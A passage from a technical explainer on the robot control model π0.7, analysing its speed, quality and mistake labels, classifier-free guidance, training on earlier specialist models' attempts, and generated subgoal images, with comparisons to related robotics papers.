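| Quality | Score for the episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | True or false for each segment | False |

The 15th percentile is the length that 15% of the recordings do not exceed. For a task with 200 recordings, it is roughly the length of the 30th shortest. Ai and colleagues don't explain why they chose this figure over the minimum. One likely reason is that the shortest recordings are few and unusual, perhaps because the objects started in convenient places, so the model would have little to imitate.

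Bins of 500 steps are coarse for short tasks. At 50 steps a second, episodes of 16 and 24 seconds (800 and 1,200 steps) both get the label 1,000. The rounding hardly matters for a task that takes several minutes.

Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. Prompting the model with a low number should therefore lead to fewer repeated attempts as well as faster arm movements.

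The mistake label stays false even just after the robot has fumbled. This shouldn't prevent a recovery, because the training data can include good recoveries with that label. When an operator drops something and then picks it up cleanly, the segment showing the pickup can be labeled false.

The paper doesn't explain how to set the speed for an unseen task. Ai and colleagues always supply metadata, but setting the speed from a percentile requires past recordings of the task, and they had collected none for loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Someone could use the speed setting from a similar task or time an attempt in which a person instructs the robot.

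Transferring a task to another robot raises a related problem. Ai and colleagues tested shirt folding on the UR5e, where the same number of steps takes two and a half times as long as on the robots used to make the recordings. The paper doesn't mention converting step counts to account for this difference.

### How well a number in the prompt controls speed

A model can respond well to a speed written as ordinary text. *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on faster and slower copies of human demonstrations. Software made the faster copies by merging several small movements into fewer large ones, and the slower copies by splitting movements up. The instruction for each copy began with a phrase giving its speed as a multiple of the original.

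They also tried two methods more elaborate than plain text, feeding the speed directly into the action expert and using learned tokens. On LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, plain text and the direct method both averaged 96.8% success, and the learned tokens averaged 96.5%. This suggests that π0.7 loses little performance by having its speed label in the text.

When the prompt specified double speed, the simulated robot worked only 1.58 times as fast as normal, and its success rate fell to 89.4%, from 96.9% at normal speed. Jing and colleagues attribute the shortfall to extra corrections after failed first tries and to a low-level controller that couldn't keep up with such large movements. On a real Franka arm, settings of 1.25 and 1.5 produced speeds of 1.29 and 1.48 times normal.

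In another test, GPT-4o looked at the scene every two action chunks and chose the speed. The arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, compared with 44 of 50 at a fixed normal speed, and worked 1.21 times as fast on average. The difference in success could be due to chance, but this set-up can change the speed during a task. π0.7's label is a single number for a whole episode, so it cannot specify a slow grasp followed by a quick move across the table. π0.7 has to learn that pacing from the recordings.

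### Strengthening the labels with guidance

A label in the prompt may have only a weak effect, since the camera images alone often make one movement very likely. Ai and colleagues therefore use classifier-free guidance on the metadata to get strong performance in dexterous tasks. At each step from noise to movement, the network computes a direction with the metadata in the prompt and another without it. The software then exaggerates the difference:

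$$\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C) + \beta\left(\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C) - \nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C^{\text{uncond}})\right)$$

- $\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the movement $a$ becomes more likely fastest.
- $C$ is the full prompt, and $C^{\text{uncond}}$ is the prompt without the metadata.
- $\beta$ sets the strength. Ai and colleagues use 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2, and a value of 0 would turn guidance off.

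The same formula works on the output of a flow-matching network, which is a direction from noise to recording rather than this gradient. It works because a fixed conversion links the direction to the gradient at each step, and the formula's weights, $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$, add up to 1.

In the cup example, suppose the noise starts at −0.2. Without labels, the average target is 0.4, so the first direction is $0.4 - (-0.2) = 0.6$. With a quality of 5 in the prompt, the average target is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and the direction is 1.1. With $\beta = 1.7$, the guided direction is

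$$1.1 + 1.7 \times (1.1 - 0.6) = 1.95$$

The model takes a fifth of this as its first step, so the target moves from −0.2 to 0.19.

| Setting | First direction | Position after one step | Idealized share of rim grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 | −0.08 | 30% |
| Labels, no guidance | 1.10 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Labels, β = 1.3 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| Labels, β = 1.7 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.15% |
| Labels, β = 2.2 | 2.20 | 0.24 | 0.05% |

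The last column uses an idealized formula for what guidance does to the whole distribution of movements. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies guidance to human preferences about how a robot behaves, gives a version equivalent to

$$p_\beta(a) \propto \pi(a \mid C)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid C)}{\pi(a \mid C^{\text{uncond}})}\right)^{\beta}$$

Guidance increases the weight of movements that the label makes more likely and reduces the weight of the others. For $\beta = 1.7$, the handle gets a weight of $0.95 \times (0.95/0.70)^{1.7} \approx 1.60$ and the rim gets $0.05 \times (0.05/0.30)^{1.7} \approx 0.0024$, or about 0.15% of the total. Guidance can thus make up for imperfect labels, such as the scores of 5 given to three rim grasps.

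In practice, guidance only approximates the reweighted distribution. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026), which steers a model towards movements suited to a different robot, points out that combining directions step by step at a raised strength does not sample from it exactly. Too much guidance can also push a robot towards movements that no recording contains.

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) found such a limit with a related method that steers a model away from failed movements. When the method's strength setting was raised from 1 to 5, success at stacking cubes fell from 84.7% to 76.0%. That setting isn't comparable with β. Even ordinary guidance values need converting, because the usual formula starts from the direction without the label, so a β of 1.7 in π0.7's formula corresponds to 2.7 in the usual one.

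Guidance requires the model to produce an output for each of two prompts at every step. To save time, Ai and colleagues put both prompts in one sequence and use a mask so that neither affects the output for the other. They report no test without guidance, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of π0.7's performance depends on it.

### Eight models that fold laundry

Ai and colleagues tested the value of the labels on a task where the robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, folds it and stacks it. They ranked the human operators' recordings by folding speed and quality and made four training sets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the data. They then trained two π0.7 models from scratch on each set, one with episode metadata and one without.

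Each larger set of recordings has a lower average quality. The models with metadata kept improving as the data grew, but those without it could perform worse when trained on the larger, more mixed sets. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values.

This is good evidence that labels change the effect of poor data. In the cup example, a model with labels could at best ignore the clumsy grasps, and filtering them out would have worked equally well. In the folding experiment, the model with labels did better with the weaker recordings than without them, so it must have learned something useful from them. The experiment can't show what that was. The recordings might have taught it how to recover from mistakes, covered a wider range of starting positions or simply given it more practice handling cloth.

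The experiment covers one task, and all of its recordings came from people. It also doesn't test the three labels separately, so the speed label might account for most of the benefit. In a separate test on espresso, box and laundry tasks, removing the metadata also made π0.7 worse, mainly by reducing how many tasks it finished per hour.

Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, found a similar pattern on two other tasks, inserting a chip into a narrow slot and taking apart blocks to sort them by color. They trained models on 10, 50 and 120 hours of mixed recordings. Models trained by plain imitation improved little beyond 50 hours, while those trained with quality labels continued to improve.

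Software, rather than people, assigned those labels. A second network estimated from the camera images how far the task had progressed, and the software labelled an action as good if the estimate rose enough soon afterwards. The labels' usefulness therefore depended on how reliable the estimates were. When the second network received only the current image, the robot inserted the chip in 28% of attempts and sorted the blocks in 44%. Adding five past frames made the estimates more reliable and raised the success rates to 46% and 60%.

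Results also depended on how strict the labels were. Labelling only the top 30% of actions as good worked better for the chip, which requires short, precise movements, while the top 50% worked better for the blocks. Strict labels reduced errors during insertion but could increase failures in routine stages such as grasping, because fewer movements in those stages counted as good. π0.7 avoids some of this problem by scoring whole episodes, but its labels show less precisely which movements were good.

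### Mixed results in other models

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the most direct outside test of quality labels, reports less favorable results. The team trained three VLAs in several ways on 5,000 simulated demonstrations of uneven quality, about 35 hours in all. Plain imitation treated all the data alike, filtering kept the best half, weighting made good actions count for more, and conditioning added a quality score from 1 to 5 to the instruction, as π0.7 does. The team then fine-tuned every model on 24 new tasks and tested each model in 1,200 trials.

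The table shows their results for plain imitation and for one kind of conditioning, which scored each episode by how steadily the arm approached the object and then moved it towards the goal.

| Model | Plain imitation | With quality labels | Relative change, averaged over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | +3.9% (standard deviation 5.8) |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | +23.4% (standard deviation 45.4) |
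| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | +5.6% (standard deviation 5.4) |

The success rates come from the main training run, where SmolVLA's relative gain was 74%, but its success rate started so low that this meant fewer than four extra successes per hundred trials. Across all nine pairs of runs, the models with labels did better in six, the same in one and worse in two. For X-VLA, filtering worked better than conditioning in all four of Yan and colleagues' comparisons in the main run.

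They also trained π0.5 on a larger set of simulated demonstrations and tested it on a real arm. It succeeded in 78 of 240 trials (32.5%) with labels and 76 of 240 (31.7%) without. Specifying top quality at run time didn't always help either. After fine-tuning with the label, X-VLA did slightly better in all three runs when the prompt left the label out.

These results are evidence that quality labels don't reliably improve every model. They are weaker evidence about π0.7, because the set-ups differ. Yan and colleagues used only a quality score, without speed labels, mistake labels or guidance. Software computed the scores from progress towards the goal, and they agreed only moderately with human judgments (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

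Their models were also fine-tuned on demonstrations that all had a score of 5, with the score randomly omitted from some. The score therefore no longer distinguished good demonstrations from bad ones, and fine-tuning may have weakened the meaning the models had learned for it earlier. π0.7 performs its tasks without this kind of fine-tuning.

The amount of data may matter too. With 1,000 or 2,500 demonstrations, π0.5 did worse with labels than without them, and it did slightly better with them only at 5,000. This may be because a model needs many examples to learn what a score means, but the gap at 5,000 is too small to establish a trend.

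### One model or two for failures

Zheng and colleagues tested a design closer to π0.7's use of failed attempts. They started from π0.5 and collected successes, failures and corrected versions of failures in a simulator. They trained one model on all of these, with the word "success" or "failure" in front of each task description. Their own design instead had two action generators that shared a backbone. One learned only from successes and corrections and the other only from failures, and the software steered the robot away from the second generator's output.

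| Task | Successes and corrections only | One model with outcome labels | Two generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 76.7% | 72.0% | 84.7% |
| Lift a peg upright | 80.0% | 75.3% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 92.0% | 82.5% | 98.0% |
| Place a bowl and a spoon | 45.3% | 45.3% | 56.7% |
| Place a can and a banana | 56.0% | 54.7% | 71.3% |

The single model with outcome labels did worse than the two generators on all five tasks. It also never beat the model trained without raw failures, so in this test the labels did not make the failures useful. Rewording the labels didn't help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that separate training keeps failed movements from altering the part of the network that produces good ones.

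π0.7 differs from their single model in scale and in the detail of its labels. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,000 simulated attempts, and π0.5 had not learned what their outcome labels meant beforehand. π0.7 had its labels throughout training on a far larger and more varied collection.

The "failure" label also applied to a whole attempt. If the robot reached for a cube correctly and then dropped it, the reach was labeled a failure too. π0.7's mistake label can mark only the drop, though the quality score still applies to the entire episode.

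π0.7 uses the same action expert for good and bad movements, so training on failures could in principle make its good movements worse. The folding experiment showed no sign of this, but it used only recordings of human operators. Recordings of a model controlling the robot are closer to the failures that Zheng and colleagues collected, and they need a separate test.

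## What does π0.7 gain from earlier models' own attempts?

The best-documented rollouts in π0.7's training data come from π∗0.6, a group of specialist models that practiced making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

### How a specialist learns from practice

Physical Intelligence trained the specialists with a method called Recap ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). According to *π∗0.6*, it first trained a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the company fine-tuned a copy of this model on demonstrations of that task and had the copy attempt the task hundreds of times. In some attempts, a person took over when the robot made a mistake. People also judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The company then trained a new specialist on all the recordings of the task so far, and repeated the process for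 some tasks.

Judging an attempt only as a whole doesn't show which movement caused a failure. The company's announcement of *π∗0.6* gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot may struggle to insert the portafilter because of an earlier mistake, grasping it at a bad angle.

Recap looks for such mistakes with a second, smaller network, the value function. This network estimates from the camera images how the rest of the attempt will go. Every time step costs one point and a failure costs a large penalty, so the estimate falls when the robot loses time or failure becomes more likely. The change in the estimate gives each movement a score, its advantage:

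$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

- $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, which is −1 for every step before the end of the attempt.
- $V(o_t)$ is the value function's estimate at time $t$. For an attempt that is certain to succeed, it is minus the number of steps left.
- $N$ is how far ahead the calculation looks. For the specialists it is 50 steps, or one second.

If the estimate is −2,000 before the grasp and −1,920 after a good one, the advantage is $-50 - 1{,}920 + 2{,}000 = 30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If a bad grasp lowers the estimate to −2,600, the advantage is −650. The grasp gets this low score even though the robot has not yet tried to insert the portafilter.

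The software labels movements above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, except for human corrections, which it always labels positive. At run time, the prompt contains the positive label. The company usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the model was already reliable but slow, the company labelled only about 10% as positive.

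On espresso and the hardest laundry item, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The company also trained a model on the same T-shirt and shorts data using advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor movements little weight. That model succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly.

### What the recordings contain

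| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Rounds of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | None | 2 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Not stated |
| Boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 2 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 1 |

The figures for the box task follow the main text of *π∗0.6*, but an appendix describes the autonomous attempts as demonstrations. The T-shirt task has no corrections because people found it hard to step in usefully once the robot was nearly as fast as an expert operator.

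The recordings also show the robot recovering from mistakes, which polished demonstrations rarely include. When flattened boxes stuck together, the robot picked up several and had to put the extras back. In one laundry episode, its left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt, so the robot had to fold it again.

In each round, the model from before that round's training collected the data. Espresso had only one round, so a model fine-tuned on demonstrations made all 843 of those attempts, with human help in about half of them. π0.7 can therefore learn the finished specialist's skill only from other recordings. Such recordings probably exist, because Ai and colleagues also trained on episodes from model evaluations, but they do not report how many came from finished specialists.

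### From several specialists to one model

Ai and colleagues describe this use of the recordings as a kind of "distillation", which means training one model to reproduce what another does. They do not list Recap's advantage label in π0.7's metadata, so the speed, quality and mistake labels have to serve the same purpose.

At run time, the speed label is set to the 15th percentile of a task's episode lengths, which can steer π0.7 towards the specialist's behavior even if most recordings are slower. For example, if a task has 1,000 recordings and the 200 shortest are a specialist's successes, the 15th percentile is about the length of the 150th shortest, which is one of the specialist's.

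In that example, the label sets a slower pace than the specialist's typical attempt, since 149 of the specialist's 200 episodes are shorter. If the specialist had made the 500 shortest recordings instead, the same label would set a faster pace than its typical attempt. This is one way π0.7 could surpass the specialist it learned from, but the specialists' actual share of the data is unpublished. The quality label is still necessary because an attempt can also be short if the robot fails early.

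### How π0.7 compares with the Recap specialists

Ai and colleagues compared a single π0.7 model with the π∗0.6 specialist for each task, measuring success rate and throughput (successes per hour). They divided π0.7's throughput by the specialist's, so a result of 1 means the two had equal throughput.

| Task | Requirements for success | π0.7's throughput |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Fold one item and stack it | Comparable to the specialist's |
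| Hardest laundry item | Fold a button-up shirt and stack it | Higher |
| Espresso | Grind, tamp and extract a double shot, then serve it | Comparable to the specialist's |
| Box building | Fold a flat box without major damage | Higher |

The paper plots the values but doesn't give exact numbers. The company's announcement, also by Ai and colleagues, says the success rates are the same as the specialists'.

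The results support using one model in place of the specialists. They are weaker evidence that a general model is better than a specialist of the same generation, because the specialists were built on π0.6, while π0.7 also has a memory for recent images, richer prompts and more varied training data. A stricter test would be to apply Recap to π0.7 and compare the result with the original π0.7.

The box task also seems to be shorter than the one in the earlier paper, where the robot had to label the box and place it in a crate as well as fold it. The success rates in the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

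### Specialists trained on demonstrations

For ten other tasks, the specialists had learned from demonstrations, without Recap. Three of these tasks (the sandwich, the inside-out shirt and the door) come from the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges that Physical Intelligence tackled with fine-tuned models in December 2025. The last four tasks in the table require memory. Ai and colleagues scored all ten by task progress, the share of the available points that the robot earned.

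| Task | Points | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter sandwich | 9 | Spread, close and cut the sandwich, then push the plate away |
| Inside-out T-shirt | 7 | Turn the torso and both sleeves the right way out, then fold and stack the shirt |
| Door | 3 | Open a self-closing door and drive through without hitting the frame |
| Zucchini | 3 | Pick up the knife, cut thin slices and put the knife back |
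| Peeling | 9 | Peel a fruit or vegetable, put it in a bowl and clear away the scraps |
| Trash | 12 | Remove the old bag, fit a new one and put the can back |
| Three mugs | 4 | Place each mug on the coffee machine once |
| Hidden object | 4 | Open the right drawer at the first try, take out the object and close the drawer |
| Coffee beans | 5 | Put exactly two scoops in the grinder and close the lid |
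| Window | 5 | Spray the glass, wipe it dry and throw away the towel |

π0.7 came close to the specialists on the first six tasks. On the four memory tasks, it did as well as or better than versions of π0.6 with memory that the company had fine-tuned for them. These values, too, appear only in plots.

Task progress is a more lenient measure than success because it gives partial credit. A robot that peels a whole cucumber and puts it in the bowl, but leaves all the scraps on the board, earns 6 of 9 points, or 67%. Task progress also doesn't directly measure speed, which Recap improved most. Matching a specialist trained only on demonstrations is therefore an easier test than matching one trained with Recap.

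π0.7's past images go back only five seconds, and swapping three mugs, one of the memory tasks, probably takes longer than that. The model that writes the subtasks can take its own earlier instructions as input, which could help it keep track of the mugs. The paper doesn't explain whether this happened in these tests.

### What happens without the rollouts or the labels

Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the rollouts and another without the metadata. The full model beat both on the espresso, box and two laundry tasks, most clearly in throughput, but the paper again gives the values only in plots.

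Throughput has more room to improve than success rate does. If a robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts, raising that to 100% would increase its throughput by only 11%, whereas working twice as fast would double it. The version without metadata also has no speed label, so users can't prompt it to work as fast as the fastest recordings.

The result is good evidence that the rollouts help overall, but not that the failures do, because the version without rollouts lost both the failed attempts and the specialists' fast successes. The successes may account for the whole gain, and the failures may add nothing or even do some harm, as raw failures did in Zheng and colleagues' single-model test. A version of π0.7 trained only on successful rollouts would help settle this.

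Recap's own results have a similar limit. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, from July 2026, a model specialized for T-shirts and shorts did worse when trained without the autonomous attempts, but that test also removed successes and failures together.

To test directly whether the rollouts depend on the metadata to be useful, Ai and colleagues would also need a version with neither rollouts nor metadata. They could then measure how much the rollouts add with and without metadata. They made a similar comparison in their folding experiment, but with human recordings instead of rollouts.

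### How much task-specific work remains

π0.7 uses the same weights for every task, so Ai and colleagues are right that it performs these tasks "without any task-specific post-training". But for espresso, boxes and laundry, it learned from the attempts of other models that the company had already fine-tuned for each task. Much of the task-specific training therefore happened before π0.7's own training began.

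To add another skill at this level the same way, the company would again need demonstrations, a specialist model and hundreds of attempts. People would have to reset the scene, judge the results, sometimes take over, and score the recordings for π0.7's metadata. If every earlier attempt had run to the time limit used in the tests, the practice would have taken about 47 hours of robot time for espresso and 320 hours for boxes.

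Computing is probably a smaller obstacle for the specialist. *π∗0.6* reports that each round of Recap took 20 to 520 hours on one H100 processor. The average was about 200 hours, or about a day on eight processors. π0.7 would then need further training on the new recordings, and the company hasn't published how much computing that would take. It could share that computing among many new skills by adding them in the same training run.

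With this approach, the first version of a highly polished skill therefore still takes nearly as much work. The company saves work later because it can maintain one model instead of one per task and reuse the recordings to train that model's successors.

A less polished skill may take less work to teach. π0.7 nearly matched the specialists trained on demonstrations, which suggests that adding a task's demonstrations to the general training data can sometimes be enough to teach one. This evidence is incomplete, because π0.7's training data may also include evaluation episodes from those specialists.

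Another Physical Intelligence method, RL tokens, may also reduce the amount of practice robots need. It trains a small additional policy from minutes or hours of robot experience and leaves the full model unchanged. It targets precise, delicate movements, while Recap improves long tasks as a whole. RL tokens could help with a step such as inserting the portafilter, but a robot would still have to learn the rest of the espresso routine some other way.

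## How do generated pictures of the next step guide the robot?

Unlike speed and quality labels, which can make a robot do a familiar task better, subgoal images specify where its gripper should go. While the robot works, a separate image generator takes the current camera views and generates images of how they should look at the end of the current step. Ai and colleagues call this generator a "lightweight world model", although it has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7.

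### Two easier problems in place of one

The pictures for "open the fridge door" show the grip, which arm to use, and how far the door should open. They also match the robot's viewpoint, so the network doesn't have to convert a phrase like "low on the handle" into a place in the image.

Drawing a picture first splits the robot's problem in two. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the split as

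$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \int p(v \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, \ell, v)\, dv$$

- $a$ is the movement, $o$ is what the robot observes now, and $\ell$ is the instruction.
- $v$ stands for future camera views.
- $p(v \mid o, \ell)$ covers what the scene should look like next.
- $p(a \mid o, \ell, v)$ covers which movement leads there.

The integral adds up every possible future, but a real system draws one and acts on it.

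In the earlier example of picking up a cup, 70% of the recordings showed a handle grasp and 30% a rim grasp. If the prompt includes a picture of the gripper on the handle, nearly all the recordings that match it are handle grasps, so π0.7 should rarely pinch the rim. The choice of grasp then depends on the image generator, which is a good reason to give the generator the speed, quality and mistake labels too, as Ai and colleagues do.

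π0.7 still has to find the movement, which is the inverse dynamics problem. If the gripper is 10 centimetres to the left of the handle and the picture shows it closed around the handle, the arm has to move about 10 centimetres to the right and the gripper has to close. Finding that answer doesn't require knowing what a fridge is. But two frames don't settle everything. They leave open the speed, the path around an obstacle and how hard to grip, and π0.7 has to get these from the rest of the prompt and from what it learned in training.

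Generating a picture of the next step requires more knowledge of the world, but no joint commands. A video of a person opening a fridge shows how the scene changes, even if software can't recover the positions of the person's fingers. The generator can therefore learn from data that contains no robots, and that knowledge reaches π0.7 through the pictures.

### How the generator learned to draw the next step

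The generator started as BAGEL, a model that can interpret, edit and generate images. Generating a picture of the robot opening a fridge door is similar to editing an image, since most of the kitchen stays the same while the door and the arm move.

Ai and colleagues credit SuSIE, a 2023 robot control method, with the idea of starting from an image-editing model already trained on web data. Kevin Black, the first author of the SuSIE paper, also worked on π0.7. Ai and colleagues also cite work from as early as 2018 on the broader idea of having a robot pursue generated goal images.

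Each robot example for the generator consists of a subtask instruction, three camera views from one moment and the same three views from the last moment of that labelled segment. Training adjusts the generator's weights, $\psi$, to reduce its error in drawing the last moment:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}\left(g_t^{\star},\ g_{\psi}(o_t, \hat{\ell}_t, m)\right)\right]$$

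- $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the part of the data with especially good subtask labels.
- $g_t^{\star}$ is the real set of views at the end of the segment.
- $g_\psi$ is the generator, which receives the current views $o_t$, the subtask $\hat{\ell}_t$ and the episode metadata $m$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}$ is the flow-matching loss, which measures the error.

The paper prints "max" in front of this expression, but training minimizes a loss, so Ai and colleagues must have meant "min". The method is the same as in π0.7's action expert, except that it turns noise into images instead of joint positions.

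BAGEL has two halves of 7 billion parameters each. One processes tokens from a vision encoder, which captures what the objects are, and the other processes tokens from an image compressor, which preserves fine detail. BAGEL receives the current views in both forms. These use different resolutions and patch sizes, but both divide an image into 32 by 24 patches, or 768 tokens.

The three cameras supply 4,608 tokens, and the three pictures being generated add 2,304. Ai and colleagues put the total at nearly 10,000, and the rest is probably text and extra copies for guidance. Information passes between the three pictures as they are generated, which should help keep the gripper's position consistent across the front and wrist views.

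The robot recordings and first-person human videos for this training needed precisely timed labels, because timing strongly affected the quality of the pictures. If a segment called "open the fridge door" ends a second late, its last frame may show the gripper already reaching for the milk, and the generator learns to draw the wrong result. Ai and colleagues also mixed in public image-editing and video datasets to preserve what BAGEL had already learned.

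### Learning from pictures that may be wrong

π0.7 itself trains on both real and generated pictures. The real ones come from later in the same recording. A quarter of them show the end of the current segment, as the generator's pictures do, and three quarters show a random moment within the next four seconds.

The model needs to train on this range because the gap between the scene and the picture shrinks as the robot works. π0.7 predicts movement in one-second chunks of 50 steps. About a quarter of the near-future frames therefore show a moment inside the predicted chunk, where the picture almost determines the movement. The rest show where the arm should be heading after the chunk ends.

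Real future frames also turn failed recordings into correct examples of how to reach the result shown in the frame. If the robot knocks over a cup, the frame from two seconds later shows the cup on its side, and the recorded movement is a good way to get it there. At run time, the generated picture should show the cup upright.

Real frames are more accurate than the generator's pictures, which might show a handle of the wrong shape or a gripper two centimetres from where it could hold the door. If π0.7 had trained only on real frames, it would have learned to match every detail of a picture. Ai and colleagues therefore had the generator draw many pictures for the training recordings and paired them with the movements the robots had really made.

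Suppose a generated picture shows the gripper beside the handle, but in the recording the gripper ends up on the handle. Training teaches π0.7 to reproduce the recorded movement, so it should learn to take the general aim from the picture and the exact position from its cameras. Ai and colleagues don't say what share of the pictures in the training data were generated, and they don't report testing a version trained without generated pictures.

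### The pictures on a timeline

At run time, the generator starts a new set of pictures when the subtask changes or when four seconds have passed since the last set. Ai and colleagues took the four-second interval from SuSIE. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

The table follows an invented example, for a robot that takes 50 commands a second and starts a new prediction every 25 steps.

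| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The generator draws the pictures for "open the fridge door", and π0.7 computes its first chunk |
| 0 seconds | The arm starts to move |
| Every 0.5 seconds | π0.7 starts a new chunk, using the latest text and pictures |
| 4 seconds | The door is half open, and the generator starts a new set from the current views |
| 5.25 seconds | The new set replaces the old one |
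| 7 seconds | The door is open, the subtask changes to "pick up the milk", and the generator starts again |
| 8.25 seconds | The pictures of the gripper holding the milk arrive |

The refresh at four seconds is useful if something has gone wrong, such as the gripper slipping off the handle, because the new set of pictures can reflect it. By the time the first set leaves the prompt, the camera views it was based on are about six and a half seconds old.

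Between 7 and 8.25 seconds, the text of the prompt is about the milk, but the pictures still show the open door. The robot takes about 62 steps in that time. π0.7 may then not start its next chunk for another half second, and that chunk can take up to 127 milliseconds to be ready. New pictures can therefore take almost 1.9 seconds to affect the movement, while a new instruction takes at most about 0.6 seconds.

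π0.7's training should limit the harm from outdated pictures. Some of the real frames show a moment almost zero seconds ahead, so they look the same as the current scene, yet the recorded movement continues for a full second. The model can learn from these examples that it shouldn't stop just because the scene already matches the picture. The opposite mismatch probably occurs in training too. Near the end of a segment, a frame from three seconds ahead can show the next step while the text still describes the current one.

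Generating the pictures this quickly takes a lot of computing power. The generator turns noise into images in 25 steps of about 50 milliseconds each, while π0.7 generates its movements in five steps. Each image step applies classifier-free guidance for both the text and the current images. Ai and colleagues divide the work among four H100 processors and use 8-bit numbers for the largest calculations, which makes them faster but less precise.

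Running the image generator, π0.7 and the model that writes subtasks for one robot takes five H100s if the last two share one, or six if they don't. On a long step, though, the generator is busy for only 1.25 of every 5.25 seconds, so several robots could probably share it.

### Does a robot need pictures while it works?

The pictures are optional in the prompt, and Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with and without them. The pictures improved its performance on unusual instructions, on unfamiliar kitchen tasks where a person coached it, and on folding shirts with a new robot. On short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, it did about equally well either way.

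Yuan and colleagues studied the same question in world action models (WAMs), which learn to predict both future video and robot movements. Many WAMs generate a short video of the future before or while they choose a movement. The benefit could come from having that video at run time, or from what the network learned about the physical world by training to predict video.

To separate the two, they built four versions of one model by adding an action expert with 1 billion parameters to Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion. The main version, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video in training but skips this step at run time. Its movement tokens can't access the future frames even in training, so the model doesn't come to depend on those frames. The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboTwin (two-armed robots) and LIBERO.

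| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and movement together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then movement | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Learning to predict video raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points, while generating video at run time raised or lowered it by about 1 point. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and the version that generated video first took 810.

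Yuan and colleagues also had real robots fold towels after training on 60 hours of demonstrations. The version that had never learned to predict video succeeded 10% of the time. The version that generated video first had the highest success rate of the four, while Fast-WAM worked faster. Ordinary π0.5, which had earlier robot training, succeeded more often and worked faster than all of them.

The simulated averages combine tasks with very different results. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 51% and 53.5% for the two versions that generated video. But it moved a stapler onto a pad in only 70.5% of attempts, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two. Generating video first also gave slightly better results on LIBERO's longest tasks (97.6% against 95.2%). Pictures at run time may therefore help with some movements and hinder others.

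The tests also used tasks that the models had trained on. A model that has practiced a task many times doesn't much need a picture of the next step. π0.7 benefited from pictures mainly in unfamiliar situations, which this experiment didn't cover.

### The same question in a larger model

All four people who wrote the Fast-WAM paper work at Galaxea, a Chinese robot company. On 24 November 2026, Galaxea released G0.7, a larger model based on the same principle that can run with or without generating future frames. *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (杨, 2026), a report on the news site DoNews, gives the company's results for both modes.

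| Measure | Without future frames | With future frames |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress on real robots, after training for the tasks | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| Successes without task-specific training | 39 of 75 | 39 of 75 |
| Time to carry out the same six chunks | 6.9 seconds | 8.7 seconds |

Without future frames, G0.7 computes a chunk in 60 milliseconds on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Generating the frames first takes 7.6 times as long, or about 456 milliseconds. If the robot also computes each chunk while carrying out the previous one, as π0.7 does, the six chunks take 6.2 seconds.

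G0.7 had no extra training for the 75 attempts, so they partly address the gap in the Fast-WAM tests. But they involved only picking things up and putting them down, and the report doesn't describe how much the objects or instructions differed from the training data. With so few attempts, a true difference of ten percentage points between the modes could also easily have gone unnoticed.

The choice of training data made a much clearer difference. When Galaxea added first-person human video to the robot data, the success rate without task-specific training rose from 12% to 54% on one of its robots. This fits the view that video is most valuable during training, although human video can also teach a model about new objects and tasks whether or not the model learns to generate pictures of them.

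G0.7 can also use real images of a task instead of generated ones. In one test, the robot watched a person sort objects and then had to sort seven objects into three boxes by the same rule. It succeeded in 66.7% of attempts under conditions unlike its training. 网易's *看一遍就会，60ms出手，最强生产力模型来了* (2026) reports 40.0% for Long-WAM, a rival model designed for long memory. π0.7's generator couldn't supply such a rule because it works only from the current views, the subtask and the metadata, so someone would have to put the rule into words.

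### Why the results may not carry over to π0.7

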